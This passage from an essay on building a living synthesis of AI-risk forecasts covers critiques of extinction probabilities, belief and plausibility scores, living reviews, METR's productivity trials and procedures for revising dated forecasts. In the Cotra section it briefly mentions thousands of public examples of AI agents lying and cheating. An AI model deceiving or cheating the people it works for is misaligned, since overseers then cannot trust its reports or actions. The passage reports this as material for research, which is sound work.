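Some critics would leave out the numbers for the gravest risks. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a government may not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It has to be able to explain the probability behind a costly policy, such as a ban on openly released models. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic, and think that all three fail:

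- **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Extinct animals and the industrial revolution are much too unlike superintelligence to give a number.
- **Theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable model of technology and politics.
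- **Track record.** People may trust a forecaster who has often been right. But success at predicting elections wouldn't make someone credible about an alien landing, and ordinary scores hardly register errors about rare events.

They support the last point with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G does the same but never reports a probability below 1%, so G would report a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only 1% of events, and only slightly. To be 95% sure that F outscores G, you would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

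These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different events, few of which are rare. If they forecast the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand would usually be enough to detect the error under the logarithmic score. But nobody has a thousand rare events that resemble an AI catastrophe, so the conclusion still holds for extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster who wants to be safe will choose the upper end of their range. A small probability of a vast loss can then seem to justify almost any policy.

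Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor still see a role for predictions of AI milestones and economic effects, and want forecasters to publish their methods and evidence, as the organisers of the 2022 tournament did. In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they don't attach probabilities to their own view of AI but make predictions that could show it to be wrong.

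One reader objected that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They have no better basis for that claim than others have for their numerical estimates. Their essay partly answers this by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it concerns who must justify a policy and doesn't reduce the risk.

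Another reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends probabilities because they show who predicts AI progress accurately and because they complement scenarios. This defence works for AI milestones but gives little support to probabilities of extinction.

A stronger reason to publish numbers is that vague words hide disagreements. Narayanan and Kapoor write that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times higher than they would associate with that label, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%. Without the numbers, they and Khan might have thought they agreed.

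Cotra is far more worried about AI than they are, but she has more sympathy for their essay than most people who share her concerns do. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are informative, because the rules have to work for biased people too. She thinks that if governments relaxed their standards of evidence, the result would more likely be vaccine bans and other harmful policies than careful AI regulation.

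But she also thinks these conservative standards have a serious chance of getting everyone killed, because AI changes faster than scientists can study it. In 2025, her colleagues at METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools seemed to slow down experienced programmers. When they tried to repeat it with newer tools, the design failed because participants dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on to avoid the risk of having to do their normal work without AI.

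Cotra still has some hope that scientists can agree in time to justify serious technical standards. They no longer need to speculate about whether people will build AI agents or connect them to the internet, and they have thousands of public examples of agents lying and cheating to study. She doesn't estimate how likely they are to succeed. Her disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore partly about how long it takes to establish a finding about AI risk compared with how long the AIs it concerns remain current, which a synthesis could investigate.

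The argument against publishing is weak in the 2029 case because the probabilities aren't tiny, the answer will come soon, and the question is about a milestone. The staff should print both numbers with their dates and exact wording. They should publish extinction estimates only alongside the forecasters' reasons, and mark them as judgements that nobody can check against a track record.

### Belief and plausibility

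A single probability also can't show how much of it comes from evidence and how much from ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes reporting two more numbers. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

In his example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. How likely is a star on the next roll?

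- Only one side definitely has a star, so the belief is 1/6.
- Only two sides definitely don't, so the plausibility is 4/6.
- One in three of the sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable probability is 1/3.

Lohn writes such a judgement as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and the probability is C/(C + N).

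People with very different probabilities could therefore have the same belief. Lohn uses the starting medians of the sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 study, 0.1% and 25%. The sceptics could assign 0.0005 to the evidence for a catastrophe, 0.4995 to the evidence against it and 0.5 to what they don't know. The concerned group could assign 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998. Both groups would then see equally little evidence for a catastrophe, but they would disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know.

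The same could apply to the 2029 case. With invented numbers, Erdil might answer 0.05, 0.20 and 0.75, which gives a probability of 20% and a plausibility of 80%. Kokotajlo might answer 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which gives 50% and 60%. Erdil would then consider an explosion less probable than Kokotajlo does, but harder to rule out. That would fit Erdil's comment to Patel that the existing evidence doesn't justify high credence in an explosion.

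When ignorance is high, small changes in the inputs can change the probability a lot. If the certainty of catastrophe is 0.001 and the certainty of no catastrophe is 0.003, the probability of catastrophe is 25%. Changing the first number to 0.004 raises the probability to 57%, though hardly anyone could justify or refute that change.

Combining experts' estimates is also difficult. Lohn gives an example in which two experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe and no weight to ignorance. One standard rule gives a combined plausibility of 4.2%, while another treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that these numbers are as much an attempt to quantify the unknowable as probabilities are.

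The proposal is most useful as two interview questions: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't? The staff can print the answers beside the probability and leave out the combined figures.

### What a summary leaves out

Most readers will see only the summary, so a careful entry is of little use if the summary omits its qualifications. One dispute about this kind of omission concerns a survey of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* compares the institute's February 2026 blog post with the full report published alongside it.

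ForecastBench measures how accurately AIs forecast, using a score that superforecasters achieved in 2024 as the human standard. In the blog post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting. The superforecasters' median date for an AI to beat that score was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public.

The blog post left out why many forecasters thought this would mean less than it seemed to. Many of the questions are about weather, sport and finance, where AIs benefit from having more data. The human score comes from 2024 and AIs now answer different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Developers can also enter many models, and one respondent expected that "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". A forecaster could give an early date for these reasons without being optimistic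 about AI's judgement.

The complaint is fair about the word "bullish" but overstates what was missing. The dates were correct, and the blog post mentioned that people debate the milestone's significance. Good Judgment also sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in how people compare them with AI. The institute could have answered most of the objection with one sentence: "The median superforecaster expects an AI to beat the 2024 human score by 2028, but many think the test favours AI."

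Patel's summary of the 2029 conversation has a similar problem. He writes that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year", although Kokotajlo had told him that even full automation of AI research might not come until 2028 or 2029. Before publishing a summary, the staff should send each expert the sentence about them and ask what a reader would wrongly conclude from it.

### A specimen entry

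An entry on the 2029 case might look like this:

As of November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the probability at over 50% and Erdil at around 20%, according to their host's summary. Kokotajlo expects companies to automate AI research fully, perhaps in 2027, and progress then to accelerate. Erdil doubts that better software alone would sustain this feedback loop for long enough. On eight small research tasks, the best AI was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempts, but reviewers rejected both papers that AI agents wrote on open-ended questions. AI companies hold most of the data on large experiments. Staff have high confidence that AI can do the engineering for small research projects.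 They have low confidence that the loop would continue, and equally low confidence that it would stall, because evidence is limited and experts disagree.

Erdil and Kokotajlo can each correct their own position and reasons but not the other's, and either can challenge the evidence by pointing to a source. The staff are responsible for the confidence ratings and should publish a traceable account of them. If Erdil moves to 40% without giving a new reason, the staff change only his forecast and ask him why. If a company publishes data on its large experiments, the staff revise the evidence and their own confidence, but leave both forecasts as they are until the two men have seen the data.

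## Keeping the synthesis up to date

The specimen entry describes what Erdil and Kokotajlo thought in November 2026, and parts of it could be out of date by the following spring. Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades in systematic reviews, which follow a stated method for finding and assessing every relevant study. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews health care evidence, cites a study of 100 such reviews. The median review needed an update after 5.5 years, but 23% were out of date within two years and 7% on the day they appeared.

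### Living reviews in medicine

In a living review, the authors keep revising the text as new evidence appears. Cochrane (2019) recommends the format only if the question matters to decision-makers, the answer is still uncertain, and studies that could change it are likely to appear. The 2029 question meets all three conditions. The authors first publish an ordinary review and commit to rules about how often they will search for new evidence, what will make them change the text, and when they will stop updating it.

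They search the main databases every month, with one of three results:

- If they find nothing new, they change only the date of the last search.
- If they find new evidence that is unlikely to change the conclusions, they tell readers how many studies are waiting and add them later. An editor has to approve the delay.
- If the new evidence is likely to change the conclusions, they post a notice saying when to expect an update, and keep searching while they write it.

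It is hard to decide which new studies are "likely to change the conclusions", and according to Cochrane, nobody has established numerical thresholds for this. Authors can ask whether the new studies reverse the direction of an effect, alter the certainty rating or reveal a serious side effect. If studies arrive too fast to assess this way, authors can update on a fixed schedule. The busiest pilot review, on getting young children to eat more fruit and vegetables, was updated every four months. Old notices move to a history section, so readers can see what the authors knew and when.

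Updates to a living review should end when the question no longer matters, the answer is reasonably certain, or little new research is appearing. Its authors should check once a year whether any of these applies. When they stop, they should publish a final update and explain why.

Cochrane's teams have found it hard to keep living reviews up to date. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined 25 reviews from the pandemic. By June 2023, Cochrane's teams had never updated 13 of them and had updated only 4 more than once. For six reviews, the teams had promised an update every four to six months, but they kept to that schedule for only one. In the 16 treatment or prevention reviews that were still officially living, they had dealt with 118 relevant trials and missed another 119. The missing trials could have mattered, since new evidence changed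 the conclusions of at least 6 of the 12 reviews that were updated.

The authors De Silva and colleagues interviewed blamed slow editing, lost funding, the burden of screening search results and a fading sense of urgency. Some thought their conclusions still held but had no way to tell readers.

The median time from search to publication was 152 days, which would be far too slow for AI. The AI Futures Project published forecasts on 16 August 2026. At that pace, a synthesis based on a search that day would appear in mid-January 2027, two months after the project had replaced those forecasts.

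Most neglected living reviews carry no warning that they are out of date. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* cites a survey of 76 living reviews. Of those with a schedule, 42% had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update, and none of the 76 had a retirement notice. A review that far behind is no longer living under the definition in *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews*. The staff of an AI synthesis could apply a stricter rule by having software put a warning on any entry that nobody has checked by its due date.

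### One author instead of a team

Making one person responsible is simpler. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, funds living literature reviews. *What is a Living Literature Review?* (Clancy, 2024) describes such a review as a continuously updated online collection of accessible articles on one academic topic. A single expert writes most of it and answers for its accuracy. Clancy writes one about research on science and innovation, and Florian Jehn writes one about the collapse of societies. Clancy argues that readers can learn over time how far to trust a single author, and that the author should explain how researchers reached their conclusions.

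The funding typically covers a quarter to a third of the author's time, or about 43 to 58 hours a month for someone who works 40 hours a week. In an evaluation of pilot living reviews in medicine, authors spent between 5 minutes and 32 hours a month. The single author therefore spends more time on the work than any of those authors did, but a medical review also needs several authors, editors and a search specialist.

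This format has a weakness when the subject is a disagreement, because one person's taste decides which side looks stronger. A project could still put one named editor in charge of the text, as long as Erdil and Kokotajlo control the statements of their own positions.

### Why findings about AI expire so quickly

The METR trials of AI programming tools that Cotra cites show how quickly a finding can become outdated. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

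METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer AI tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) concluded that the data were too unreliable to show AI's current effect on developer productivity. A growing share of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

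Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent ran also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

In the raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included no effect. The real speed-up was probably larger, since the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were the most likely to be missing from the data. The original result is still evidence about the tools of early 2025, but the claim "AI slows programmers down", written without a date, became misleading within a year.

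METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the problem by giving everyone AI. It randomly assigned participants to one of two models and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot covered a single task and compared the models only with each other, so it can't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI. A synthesis shouldn't present "19% slower" and "1.8 times as fast" as two points on one trend.

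Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR published their post, the pilot and the assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, so even a monthly search would find several items at once.

### Three ways to track changing forecasts

Asking the same people the same question again is the clearest way to find out whether they have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with its LEAP panel in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. Panellists used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver to forecast how important AI will be by 2040. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture.

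Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed. These changes are small, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. This increase looks larger because a slight shift in a forecast can change which level is most likely.

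The same people answered both times, so newcomers can't explain the rise, but dropouts could still have affected it. About a third of the original 399 experts and superforecasters didn't complete both waves, and their forecasts might have changed differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's averages show how much the panel's forecasts changed, but not why.

A single team that publishes regular updates can give its reasons each time. The AI Futures Project made three large updates in 2026. The first two forecasts in the table are for the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, and the last is for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is harder to build.

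| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Late 2029 → mid-2028 | Early 2032 → mid-2030 | A new version of METR's measure, newly tested models, a faster trend and, for Kokotajlo, a lower bar |
| August | November 2027 | January 2030 | New forecasting methods and other changes to the model |
| November | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Mainly METR's assessment of Anthropic |

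The AI Futures Project gave different kinds of reasons in April. Some were results from new models, which are evidence about the world, but another was that Kokotajlo had lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to complete tasks that take people three years, and now thought one year was enough, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A threefold cut is about 1.6 doublings, so if the length of tasks that AIs can complete doubles every four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, or roughly a third of his total shift.

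In November, by contrast, the evidence surprised the forecasters. They calculated from METR's assessment that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo was the most bullish of them, yet less than three months earlier his version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in the model but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that their new modelling might contain mistakes. The staff of a synthesis should record the new forecasts immediately but mark the explanation for the model's failure as unfinished.

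The International AI Safety Report can't change quickly because each edition goes through several rounds of review, so Bengio's team published two shorter "Key Updates" between the first edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The October 2025 update covered AI's capabilities and what they mean for risk, and the November one covered technical safeguards and risk management. This let governments read about important developments without waiting for the next edition. But readers of the January edition couldn't see which passages the updates had made outdated. The updates also described the evidence without tracking anyone's probabilities, so they can't show how much individual experts changed their estimates in response. A project that uses this format should link each outdated passage to the update that replaces it.

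### Separating changes of mind from other changes

A forecast can move because the forecaster has learned something, or because the panel, the question or the model has changed. If the panel has changed, the staff can limit the comparison to people who answered both times. If the wording has changed, they can give half the panel the old question and half the new one. In August, Lifland and colleagues clarified that their forecasts assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so the staff shouldn't compare those dates directly with forecasts that allow for a slowdown.

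For a change of model, the staff should alter one thing at a time. A simple method that Lifland and colleagues published in August is good for practice. "Uplift" is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. Subtracting 1 from each uplift leaves a 19-fold increase, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

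Suppose, with invented results, that a survey in mid-December measures uplift at 3 and that Kokotajlo also shortens his doubling time to 3.5 months. The predicted date moves six months earlier, to late November 2027. If the staff change only the uplift, the date is late April 2028, so the new measurement accounts for one month of the change and the shorter doubling time for five. A measurement of about 2.7 wouldn't have moved the date, because it would have matched the August trend's value for December.

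Forecasts can also depend on weak evidence or on other people's opinions. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04, from METR's failed second trial, as something like a lower bound. If that were the true figure, the same formula would give the spring of 2030. He also chose a longer doubling time than he thought the data supported, partly because he was deferring to Lifland and another researcher. If they change their minds, he may change his forecast without new evidence of his own. The staff should record these links so they know which entries to check when a study fails or another researcher changes their mind.

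### A procedure for revisions

A small team could use the following routine.

1. **Date every claim.** Record when the researchers collected the evidence, when the expert gave the forecast and when someone last checked both. A survey needs a date for each answer, because news can arrive while it is open, as METR's new result on software tasks did during LEAP's spring wave.
2. **Name what will trigger a review.** For Kokotajlo's forecast, one trigger would be Anthropic releasing evidence that it redacted from METR's assessment. METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so its release could move people either way. For Erdil's, one would be data on whether small experiments predict what works at large scale. Every entry also needs a date for review if nothing happens.
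3. **Decide how much evidence is enough.** The staff could revise an entry immediately if a result makes one of its sentences false, or if either man says it changes his odds by half or more. That would take Erdil from 20% to about 27%. They can list smaller results as pending and deal with them once a month.
4. **Log what changed and why.** Label each change as new evidence, a change of mind without new evidence, or a change of panel, wording or model.
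5. **Keep withdrawn claims visible.** Cross them out, and add the reason and a link to whatever replaced them. Someone may have quoted the old version, and readers can judge a project partly by its mistakes.
6. **Say when the entry will close.** The entry on the 2029 question should get a last update after the judges rule in the middle of that year.

For the effect of AI on programmers, the log might look like this:

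| Date | Entry | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | With AI tools from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer over tasks in their own projects | New evidence |
| February 2026 | ~~AI tools slow experienced developers down~~ Withdrawn: METR thinks newer tools probably speed them up, but can't measure by how much | New evidence; trial design failed |
| November 2026 | On one research task, people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6 | New evidence on a different question |

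The first entry stays because it is still true. Only the undated generalisation had to go.

### What to automate

AIs now forecast well enough to help with monitoring. In December, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time, so the lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026.

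The result doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good, and the top four individuals were all human. The choice of bots also matters a lot, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew a similar conclusion from its own test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* repeats the objection that many of the questions favour AIs with plenty of data, and adds that the best systems may be relying on market prices.

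Both tests compare forecasts on questions that resolve fairly soon, so their results apply better to the cruxes in the 2029 case than to the ultimate question. The staff could have several strong bots forecast each crux every day and look for news when a forecast jumps suddenly. They shouldn't record the jump as an expert's change of mind.

Language models can also sort search results, but the staff should test them first. *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a plan for a living review with searches every three months, proposes testing and refining a model's instructions until it can tell relevant studies from irrelevant ones. The staff could run a similar test on a month of papers and posts about AI that they have already sorted by hand. They should look mainly for relevant items the model rejected, because nobody will see those in normal use, whereas people will notice an irrelevant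 paper that gets through.

AI-written text goes out of date as fast as human-written text. In January 2026, the page data for Longterm Wiki's *AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* included a summary, labelled as written by a language model, that said human forecasters had a significant lead over bots. This was true in the second quarter of 2025, but the lead had almost vanished by the following spring. The summary also mentioned that AI had improved in late 2024, but omitted that the gap had more than doubled by the middle of 2025.

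When text takes little effort to produce, the same figure can easily end up on dozens of pages, each of which must be corrected if the figure changes. The staff should store each forecast once and have every page draw on that record. Software can then flag any two pages that give different dates for AGI, but a person has to decide whether one page is out of date or the two refer to different milestones.

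| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Searching, removing duplicates, sending reminders and marking overdue entries | Software |
| Finding conflicting dates or changed wording, and rerunning old models on new data | Software, with staff checking what it finds |
| Summarising new evidence and drafting changes | Software, with staff checking every claim against its source |
| Deciding whether evidence changes the staff's confidence in a claim | Staff |
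| Changing an expert's forecast or reasons, or what would change their mind | The expert |

Confirming a forecast needn't take an expert long. Once a month, the staff could send Erdil his forecast, his main reason and any new evidence on his cruxes, and ask whether anything has changed. If he doesn't reply, the entry should keep his old forecast, its original date and a note that he hasn't confirmed it since. The staff could probably predict his answer by giving a language model everything he has published, but they would then be publishing the model's forecast under his name.
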